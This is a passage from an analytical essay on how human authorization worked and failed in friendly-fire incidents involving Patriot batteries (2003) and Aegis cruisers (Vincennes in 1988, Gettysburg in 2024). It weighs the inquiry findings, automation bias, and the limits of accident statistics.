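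Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The board put the time at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on human factors, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since the computer classified it. The board's figure has better support, because its investigators had witness statements from both countries and the Tornado's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his in passing in a discussion of ballistic missiles. The crew could have called the neighboring battery if it had a minute, but could have done little more than read the screen in 10 seconds.

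This authorization step met the second condition of the two-part test, since a refusal would have stopped the attack, but it probably failed the first. A real anti-radiation missile would have produced the same symbol, the same silence and a similar path toward the battery. The crew had no other information, so they could only decide whether to trust the symbol, and the danger to themselves gave them a reason to trust it.

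That trust was misplaced for anti-radiation missiles. US units engaged ten objects as ballistic missiles during the war, and nine of them were ballistic missiles. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A crew could not have known these totals on the third night of the war, but the board's criticism of the criteria implies that planners could have foreseen the problem.

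The Tornado's crew was no better informed. The airmen followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but whoever wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. There was a separate procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the airmen could have used it only if they had known that theirs had failed.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch. They still needed automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so units kept it on and put their launchers on standby. In automatic mode, Patriot fires once the computer has classified a track as a threat and a launcher is ready. With every launcher on standby, Patriot could not fire at a threatening track until somebody returned a launcher to ready, so the readiness setting served as an improvised authorization step.

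On April 2, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command center, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and judged that it and the unit it was defending were the target. Operators at both batteries and the command center grew "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile.

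The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. If the errors are independent, both batteries will be wrong about the same sortie only once in 100 million, and two matching reports are close to proof. But Hawley traces the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, and interference that affects one Patriot radar may well affect another nearby. In that case the second report adds almost no evidence. A report on the war, described by the Arms Control Association, also named interference between electronic signals as a possible contributor to this shootdown.

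The tactical director at the command center then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

Hawley believes that there was no ballistic missile and that the launch crew never knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. In Hawley's account, the seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found Lieutenant Nathan White's jet. This would explain how operators could confuse a plane with a much faster missile, a question that Central Command's summary left open. They may have been looking at a track that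 did not come from the plane. Central Command's investigators, however, held that both batteries had detected the F/A-18 itself. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

The accounts also differ about the order. In Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. This is compatible with Hawley's account if the summary describes the order by its effect, since Hawley considers the order tantamount to an order to engage. His account deserves considerable weight because his team read the documents of the boards of inquiry and interviewed people with knowledge of the events, and because only his account explains how the launchers came to fire. But he published this detail in 2017, 14 years after the event.

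If Hawley is right, the authorization step existed and worked mechanically, and leaving the launchers on standby would have prevented the attack. But the director was deciding whether to get ready, not whether to fire. People need far less evidence to get ready, because doing so seems harmless if the track turns out to be false. The director applied that lower standard, and the result was a launch. Under that arrangement, almost any worrying track would have led to a shot, even with a director who was good at telling false tracks from real missiles.

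The order also changed the kind of control that remained. A director who believed the decision to fire was still to come could in fact only veto it, by aborting a missile already in flight. An Army board later found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered the board's finding hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

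If the command center instead knowingly ordered a launch, this case resembles the Tornado's. The center could have refused, but a second battery had made the same mistake as the first, which looked like confirmation.

### The nine missiles and the other false tracks

The Army had sent Patriot to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board found that units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims success in all nine. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but crews had to defend large areas and intercept at high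 altitude in case the warheads were chemical.

A crew that had refused every shot would have spared both aircraft and let these missiles through. But the nine successes are weak evidence of the operators' judgment, because in automatic mode nobody had to approve a shot, and crews that never vetoed anything would have had the same record.

Hawley's 2017 essay mistakenly counts the shootdowns as two of 11 "ballistic missile engagements." His 2007 report gives nine engagements of missiles and two of aircraft. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) reports attacks on friendly targets in three of 12 uses, perhaps because it includes an incident on March 24. That day a Patriot battery locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The F-16 fired on the battery, but nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board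 says the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site.

The Patriot system raised other false alarms besides the two shootdowns. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent the war with a Patriot battery, described "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles. Some did not exist, and others were friendly US aircraft. Operators wondered whether what they saw was real. CBS-11 News (2004), Riggs's employer, also reported evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

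Since US units fired on only two friendly aircraft, many of these wrong nominations must have ended without a shot. Crews may have recognized them as false, or the tracks may have disappeared before anyone had to act. Only the first would count as discrimination, and it is unclear from Riggs's description which happened.

### Two explanations

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The board also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. The second was that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis warships did not reliably share their tracks or match them with one another, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The third was that Patriot operated largely automatically. The board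 recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training.

These remedies depend on one another. More operator control would not have helped the Tornado's crew much without a working IFF or a data link, because the Patriot operators would have had more authority but the same evidence. Better data links might not have saved the F/A-18 either, if they had sent a false track to more screens.

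In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the air defense branch had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable. He was troubled by what he saw as crews' lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation." The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and observed training.

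Its explanation begins with the designers, who automated functions without working out what would be left for operators to do or whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or battle procedures. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested this assumption. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

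According to detection theory, a crew that believes the machine never makes this mistake should approve every nomination, because no evidence can outweigh a verdict it considers certain. That belief alone is enough to make the authorization step ineffective. Telling the crew about even a small error rate gives it a reason to look for contrary evidence.

Training made matters worse. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized "rote drills," in which crews mastered routines instead of learning to judge unfamiliar situations. Evaluators tested them on the same routines, so crews and commanders took good scores as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, in the batteries and at battalion level. The board judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley's team put little blame on the operators, who had done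 what the Army taught them.

This account fits the British findings well, since both inquiries concluded that crews had learned to fire early and trust the system. However, it does not fully explain the two shootdowns, because other Patriot crews had much the same training and culture and shot down no friendly aircraft. Poor training can explain why crews were vulnerable, but the broken transponder, the missing codes and the misunderstood order are needed to explain why these two engagements went wrong. Hawley's team had little reason to examine those details, because other boards had already covered them and Vane had asked for the broader history.

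The evidence also doesn't establish that a skeptical crew would have held fire on the Tornado. The crew would have had to delay firing because of its doubt, while believing that a missile was coming at it. The director in the F/A-18 shootdown needed to know that launchers in automatic mode fire as soon as they are ready, and skepticism alone would not have been enough.

### The Air Force takes over the decision

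Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defense, without specific authorization from its controllers. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight," because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Patriot fired no more missiles during the invasion, and Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that needed to be intercepted.

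The new rule was a plausible improvement for aircraft, because Air Force controllers could see more of the airspace than an isolated battery and were better placed to know which aircraft were friendly. For ballistic missiles, their answer could regularly come too late, which would prevent correct attacks as well as mistaken ones. The arrangement was never tested against a real missile, so how much it would have weakened missile defense is unknown. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

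The Army made its own changes. It put satellite radios in battalion command centers to connect them with the headquarters that held authority to identify and engage targets. It also added more oversight of engagement decisions and improved the software that identifies and correlates tracks. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in their courses and to teach trainees how to query the system to check its classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right.

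Engineers also replaced the standby workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like standby, it prevents automatic launches, but it requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. Officers no longer have to use the same control to get ready as to fire.

### Later tests

The Army first tried many of its fixes in 2006 and early 2007, in an operational test of a software version called Post-Deployment Build 6. The test included a new Fire Coordination Center, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, because the branch had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. Hawley's team, which took part as evaluators, found that simulated fratricides, and the dropped tracks and lost connections that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent." Because the test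 unit had not reached its training goals, the results do not show what the new center could do with a well-prepared crew, only that the better software still needed one.

Pentagon testers found the same weakness in successive versions of Patriot. Their 2007 assessment, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, found that Build 6 increased some operators' workload and demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. It also found that Patriot worked much better with other air defense systems than it had in 2002, which reduced the isolation that had contributed to the Tornado's loss. By 2010, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) had concluded that Patriot was too complex for its operators' capabilities and training.

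In 2012, preliminary results for Build 7 again showed inadequate preparation for complex engagements. DOT&E noted that the Army had moved many experienced operators to deploying units before the test. Hawley had earlier complained that routine personnel moves took crews out of the job before they could become proficient.

The tests left out conditions relevant to the shootdowns. In 2012, the test office was still asking the Army to model IFF in its simulators, a request it had first made in 2006. A test without realistic IFF cannot show how crews treat a friendly aircraft that fails to answer. During one flight test that year, crews overheard the range's radio network as the targets were launched, although they were not supposed to be warned. A crew that knows when a target is coming does not face the long, empty watch that worried Vane. The office recommended unannounced launches within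 longer time windows.

Build 8 was meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks. According to DOT&E, its IFF at first performed worse than the previous version's in development tests and sent too many challenges. The Army changed the software to correct this. It also postponed a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the computer had mistaken the Tornado for, until 2021 because it had no suitable target. After the operational test ended in November 2017, DOT&E rated Build 8 comparable to or better than Build 7 in effectiveness, but reported continuing long-standing training shortfalls and new problems in how people and the system worked together.

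Hawley wrote in 2017 that training time had not increased substantially and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. These errors are simulated, and testers deliberately create difficult situations, so their frequency does not show how often such errors would occur in combat. But unscripted situations are the ones that human authorization is supposed to handle.

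### Patriot in combat up to 2026

Patriot crews have still been able to fire in time in recent engagements. In January 2022, US forces at Al Dhafra Air Base in the United Arab Emirates fired several Patriot interceptors at two incoming missiles. US and Emirati forces together kept both missiles from hitting the base, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Statement on Use of Patriots to Defend U.S. Forces* (2022).

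A larger test came in June 2025, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reports that US and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated the attack and that no American or Qatari personnel were hurt. In TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base, the oldest of them a 28-year-old captain.

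The authorization procedure that night, whatever it was, did not prevent Patriot from engaging. But commanders had anticipated the attack and moved most people off the base, so the crews had strong reason to believe that an incoming track was hostile. Automatic operation suits Patriot best in that situation, and the engagement is weak evidence of how the same crews would treat a friendly aircraft in a crowded sky.

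During the 2026 war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three US F-15Es over Kuwait on March 2, local time, amid attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses without naming the weapon. Later reports suggested that the weapon was not a ground-based system such as Patriot but a Kuwaiti F/A-18 whose pilot was responding to drones, though CENTCOM had not confirmed this when AVweb published *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. Patriot was also not responsible for the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, which CENTCOM blamed on "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

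## The Aegis shootdowns of 1988 and 2024

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. On a US Navy cruiser equipped with it, a team much larger than a Patriot crew does the same work, and the captain decides whether to fire. Two such decisions went badly wrong. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all of the roughly 290 people aboard. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another.

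### How information reaches the captain

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the 1988 shootdown. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Department of Defense, 1988), describes how the Vincennes's combat information center worked. When the radar picked up an aircraft, the computer gave the track a number and recorded its position, speed and altitude. Any operator could select the track and read those values on a small text display.

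An identification supervisor checked transponder replies and labeled the track. A tactical information coordinator updated the others over an internal voice circuit, and an air warfare coordinator prepared missile engagements. A more senior air warfare officer sat next to the captain, combined their reports and advised him. Only the captain and the tactical action officer could release weapons.

Captain Will Rogers learned much of what he knew about an aircraft from spoken reports. The large screens in front of him showed positions, courses and speeds but could not display current altitude. His own console could, but he usually relied on his operators because he considered them better trained to read it.

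Rogers had also rearranged the team for the Persian Gulf. He seated the officer he trusted most with air defense beside him, and that officer also had to talk to task force headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the air warfare console. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, later concluded that the new arrangement had in effect removed a double check on the operators' reports.

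Unlike Patriot in 2003, Aegis did not propose the target. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Standing orders required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy," but the crew itself decided that this one was a fighter.

### The seven minutes of Flight 655

At 10:13 that morning, Iranian time, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later, and 27 minutes late, Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airlines and the Iranian military. The table compares the data on the Vincennes's tapes with what its crew reported and did. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

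| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Labeled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military transponder code and tagged the track as an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
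| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Toward the end of this minute, began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile left the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

Fogarty estimated that Rogers first heard of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Rogers was focused mostly on the gunboats during that time, and Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide.

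Rogers's air warfare officer asked to engage at 20 miles, and headquarters had agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. The delay could have saved the airliner if accurate reports had reached him. While he waited, the aircraft climbed more than 2,000 feet, but he heard that it was descending.

After the key was turned, the air warfare coordinator still had to select a weapon, and the missile system supervisor had to confirm the order aloud and press a button to authorize firing. These steps took 17 seconds and gave two more people a chance to stop the launch, but both were carrying out the captain's order and later remembered the aircraft as low or descending.

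### How a climbing airliner became a descending fighter

The first mistake concerned the transponder. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that displayed transponder replies did not follow the track automatically. It stayed pointed at the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attributed a stray reply to the airliner.

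That reply was in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. When the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again, he received only Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The Aegis computer never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner, but the aircraft remained labeled as an F-14.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator repeated them whenever the voice circuit was free, and was eventually shouting, although his own console must have shown a climb. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist consulted by Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which people who are certain of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The crew was under plenty of stress, which could encourage this. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to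 bring the other to bear had thrown books and equipment to the floor.

Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out only ranges, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and listeners may have mistaken them for altitudes. Or he may have confused range with altitude himself.

Track numbers may also have caused confusion. The airliner was first track 4474, then 4131. During the engagement, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and a Vincennes operator briefly selected that track, whose speed was 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it was about 383. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no other aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out confusion over the old number.

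The ship did not record the internal circuit the coordinator used, so the timing of his reports depends on memory. Several operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of launch, but the airliner passed through that altitude as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit. Some memories of a descent may therefore come from after the launch. However, Rogers and his air warfare officer both testified that they had heard reports of a descent before the launch.

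Most of the other evidence against the aircraft was weak, because an airliner could easily have produced it too:

- **Silence.** The ship sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. The task force's own briefing had cautioned that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy to monitor the civilian one.
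- **Position.** The aircraft was three to four miles from the center of its air corridor, and Rogers thought airliners normally kept to the center. But the corridor was 20 miles wide, and the ship's display drew it as a single line.
- **No radar signals.** An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the ship had little chance of detecting an airliner's weather radar from that angle.

The wording of the warnings was also a problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization criticized them for using the wrong frequency and addressing an "Iranian F-14," according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, but this criticism applies only to warnings on the military frequency. Those on the civilian frequency addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, which Fogarty considered too vague for pilots to recognize as their own.

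Altitude was better evidence. Fogarty called it one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent, but Rogers's crew told him that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending when it was climbing.

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas on June 25, and they had flown a patrol on each of the eight days before the shootdown. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. But ships tended to challenge aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures did not represent overall traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control center in one week that July.

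### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the airliner with its own radar. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft to be no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two of his crew thought the track was a regular Iran Air flight and recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling in the center about a commercial aircraft.

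This is weaker evidence against Rogers than it appears. The Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was going to pass it rather than fly over it. Its captain's reasons for not seeing a threat included that path, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. Most of these would have reassured him even about a real F-14, so he may not have recognized the aircraft as an airliner.

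His crew's judgment is stronger evidence. They had heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14, but they read the transponder and altitude correctly, and some concluded that it was an airliner. The available data were therefore good enough to identify it, at least for people under less pressure. But the crew testified after they knew what the aircraft was, and that knowledge may have sharpened their memories of doubting the F-14 label.

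Their doubts had no effect on the Vincennes. By then the Sides was under Rogers's tactical control, and Fogarty's timeline lists no message from the Sides questioning the F-14 label. The Sides sent the aircraft a last warning. On the Vincennes, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the officer who had suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight. According to Crowe, nobody else in the center disputed the identification.

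### Disputes over the Fogarty report

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that no American had been negligent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crist and Crowe both supported the decision to fire but disagreed about the false reports.

Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal," and he faulted the air warfare officer for passing it on without checking the console in front of him. Crowe doubted that the report had decided the outcome. He thought that the aircraft was low enough to attack even at its true altitude, and that without the F-14 label it would still have been "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

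If Crowe is right, Rogers would probably have fired even with accurate information, so requiring his authorization gave an airliner on that path little protection. If Crist is right, Rogers could have told an airliner from an attacking aircraft, but bad reporting prevented it. Rogers testified that altitude was only one piece of information among many. But his refusal to fire at 20 miles suggests that he was looking for further evidence, which supports Crist.

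The official response put little blame on individuals. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that a Commander Lustig was faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Crist's endorsement included an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

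The crew's errors also shaped what the public first heard. Crowe initially announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The speed and altitude match the ship's report of 445 knots (512 miles an hour) and 7,800 feet. The tapes showed that Crowe was wrong on every point. In ADST's oral history collection *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), John Buche, a US diplomat who dealt with the aftermath, recalled that the government was in "full damage-control mode."

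Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, because its gunboats had started the battle and its controllers had let an airliner fly into the fighting. Iran maintained that US forces had provoked the clash and then acted recklessly, according to Wikiwand's *Iran Air Flight 655*. Fogarty found that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. He served on Crist's staff, so the command responsible for the operation was investigating itself.

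The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, describes a 1992 thesis that questioned the emphasis on stress and looked instead at organization and context. Many of Fogarty's own findings fit that approach, including the rearranged team, the screens that didn't show altitude and the device that kept picking up signals from the airport. Stress may explain why one man misread a number, but his mistake reached the captain unchecked because of how the ship was organized.

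### The Gettysburg

In December 2025, the Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation of the 2024 shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that the people around the captain did not challenge him firmly enough.

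The Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, it was the most advanced operational ship of its class because it was the first to complete a deep modernization. On the night of the shootdown, the group had just carried out its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded sooner than expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

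The Gettysburg's crew then mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for more cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship fired at two of the jets within about a minute. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire. The crew may have deliberately refused to fire, or the situation may have changed before they could.

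IFF and Link 16, a data network over which aircraft report their own positions, should both have identified the jets as friendly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both had been failing for weeks. The ship's IFF display sometimes showed outdated replies or omitted encrypted ones, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. Many people aboard knew that the ship's IFF often had problems, but those on watch did not know it was not working at the time.

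That gap in their knowledge could have led them to misjudge tracks that sent no IFF reply. Suppose a working IFF system misses one friendly aircraft in 100 and a cruise missile never replies. Other things being equal, a track without a reply is then 100 times as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft. If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, it is only twice as likely.

If the same figures apply to Link 16 and the two systems fail independently, a crew that starts with even odds and believes both are working should be 99.99 percent sure that a track missing from both is a missile. The same crew should be only 80 percent sure if it knows about the faults. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a reasonable person could become nearly certain of a wrong identification just because they didn't know the condition of the equipment.

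The crew also lacked other information that could have raised doubts. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning that night's mission. When the group reassigned some strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors with concerns. Observers on the Gettysburg later believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Anyone who believed this would have been unlikely to consider an approaching track friendly, and the crew tagged the two jets as "unknown."

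Other sensors could not fill the gap. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the engagements because a helicopter was landing on the ship. The airborne early warning plane overhead was also having radar trouble.

Attempts to stop the firing also failed. A legal officer on the strike group's staff noticed that a contact the ship had called a cruise missile was showing as friendly, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so an order that late could not have protected the second jet.

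The investigators found that Hodges's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense quotes them as calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent," but TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable." They concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the group had built up. Hodges left the ship about a month after the incident, and the Navy has not published what penalties anyone received.

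### How human authorization can add errors

The Vincennes's sensors correctly tracked Flight 655 as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. On the Gettysburg, the equipment failed to identify friendly aircraft as friendly, and the crew knew too little about the wider operation to notice. Ordering crews to trust the Aegis data would probably have helped Flight 655 but not the F/A-18s. If they had been told to distrust it, the F/A-18s might have been helped, but the Vincennes crew could have been even more likely to believe the false reports.

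A person who only approves or refuses the targets a machine proposes cannot cause an attack on anything else. An Aegis crew also identifies tracks and chooses which to engage, so it can respond to a threat the machine missed, but it can also introduce a wrong target. The airliner became a target because people identified it as a fighter. The one automatic rule for labeling enemies that Fogarty's report describes in detail applied to objects flying at 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed.

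The two inquiries also judged the captains by different standards. Crowe defended Rogers based on what was in his mind at the time. The Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available to Hodges, including what he did not know. They might have judged Rogers more harshly, since the correct altitude was on consoles within a few feet of him, and Crowe's standard might have favored Hodges, who apparently believed he was defending his ship against a missile. The opposite verdicts are therefore poor evidence that one captain used his authority better than the other.

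### The Army and the Navy compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It argued that organizational differences led the two services to use broadly similar technology in different ways. The Army relied heavily on Patriot's automatic mode, while the Navy kept people more closely involved and let commanders adjust the automation to the situation.

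The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a computer's classification, whereas the Vincennes's crew classified the airliner themselves. But the Gettysburg case suggests that the Navy's approach does not prevent excessive trust in machines, because a captain with full control over firing can still accept wrong information about what is in the air. Breaking Defense reports that investigators found crew members had trusted the ship's information too much and had failed to spot warning signs or voice concerns.

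The case does support the broader claim that organization matters. Nobody told the watch team about the IFF fault, the cruiser had trained too little with its group, and the air defense plan had not reached every unit. The crew that shot down the Tornado was similarly isolated. The Army and the Navy gave their crews different degrees of control, but neither gave them the information they needed to use it.

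However, one of the Gettysburg's problems, in its IFF software, affected ships "across the board," a Navy official told reporters. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis deficiencies. More than 30 of its surface warships took part in the sustained fighting, and one shootdown among them cannot establish whether the Navy's approach is safer than the Army's. That would require knowing how often each service's crews met friendly aircraft that looked hostile, and how often they held fire.

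## What accident reports leave out

Investigators seldom have either of those counts, because they never hear about most decisions. An inquiry usually follows when a crew wrongly approves an attack, and one can also follow when a threat gets through. After an Iranian drone strike killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on March 1, 2026, the Army produced a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026). But when a crew correctly refuses to fire on a friendly aircraft, the aircraft lands as planned and its pilot may never hear about it. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had hesitated, the computer would probably have reclassified the track, and nobody would have had a reason to write a report.

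Shootdown inquiries cover only the wrong target nominations that somebody approved. Suppose one force's crews receive 10 wrong nominations from the machine in a year and approve all 10, while another's receive 1,000 and also approve 10. Each force has 10 shootdowns to investigate, and the reports might read much alike, even though the first force's crews stopped none of the machine's errors and the second's stopped 99 percent.

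This gap also weakens conclusions about causes. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link of its own. To measure how much that raised the risk, an investigator would need to know how often other batteries without a link had received a wrong nomination and held fire. The British board traced how this mistake happened, but tracing one mistake doesn't establish how often the same conditions end harmlessly.

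### Three rates from two shootdowns

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 give very different rates depending on the denominator, the number of cases by which an analyst divides them.

| Calculation | Result | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 11 engagements | 18% | 2% to 52% | When Patriot fired, how often was the target friendly? |
| 2 of 41,000 friendly sorties | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 | How dangerous was Patriot to a friendly flight? |
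| 2 of an unknown number of wrong nominations | Unknown | Unknown | When Patriot nominated a friendly aircraft, how often did people let the attack go ahead? |

Hawley uses the first figure and calls it unacceptable. The interval is wide because there were only 11 engagements. The figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. The same two mistakes would have produced a rate of 0.2 percent if the crews had engaged 900 missiles and 100 percent if Iraq had fired none, even if the crews' ability to recognize friendly aircraft was the same in every case.

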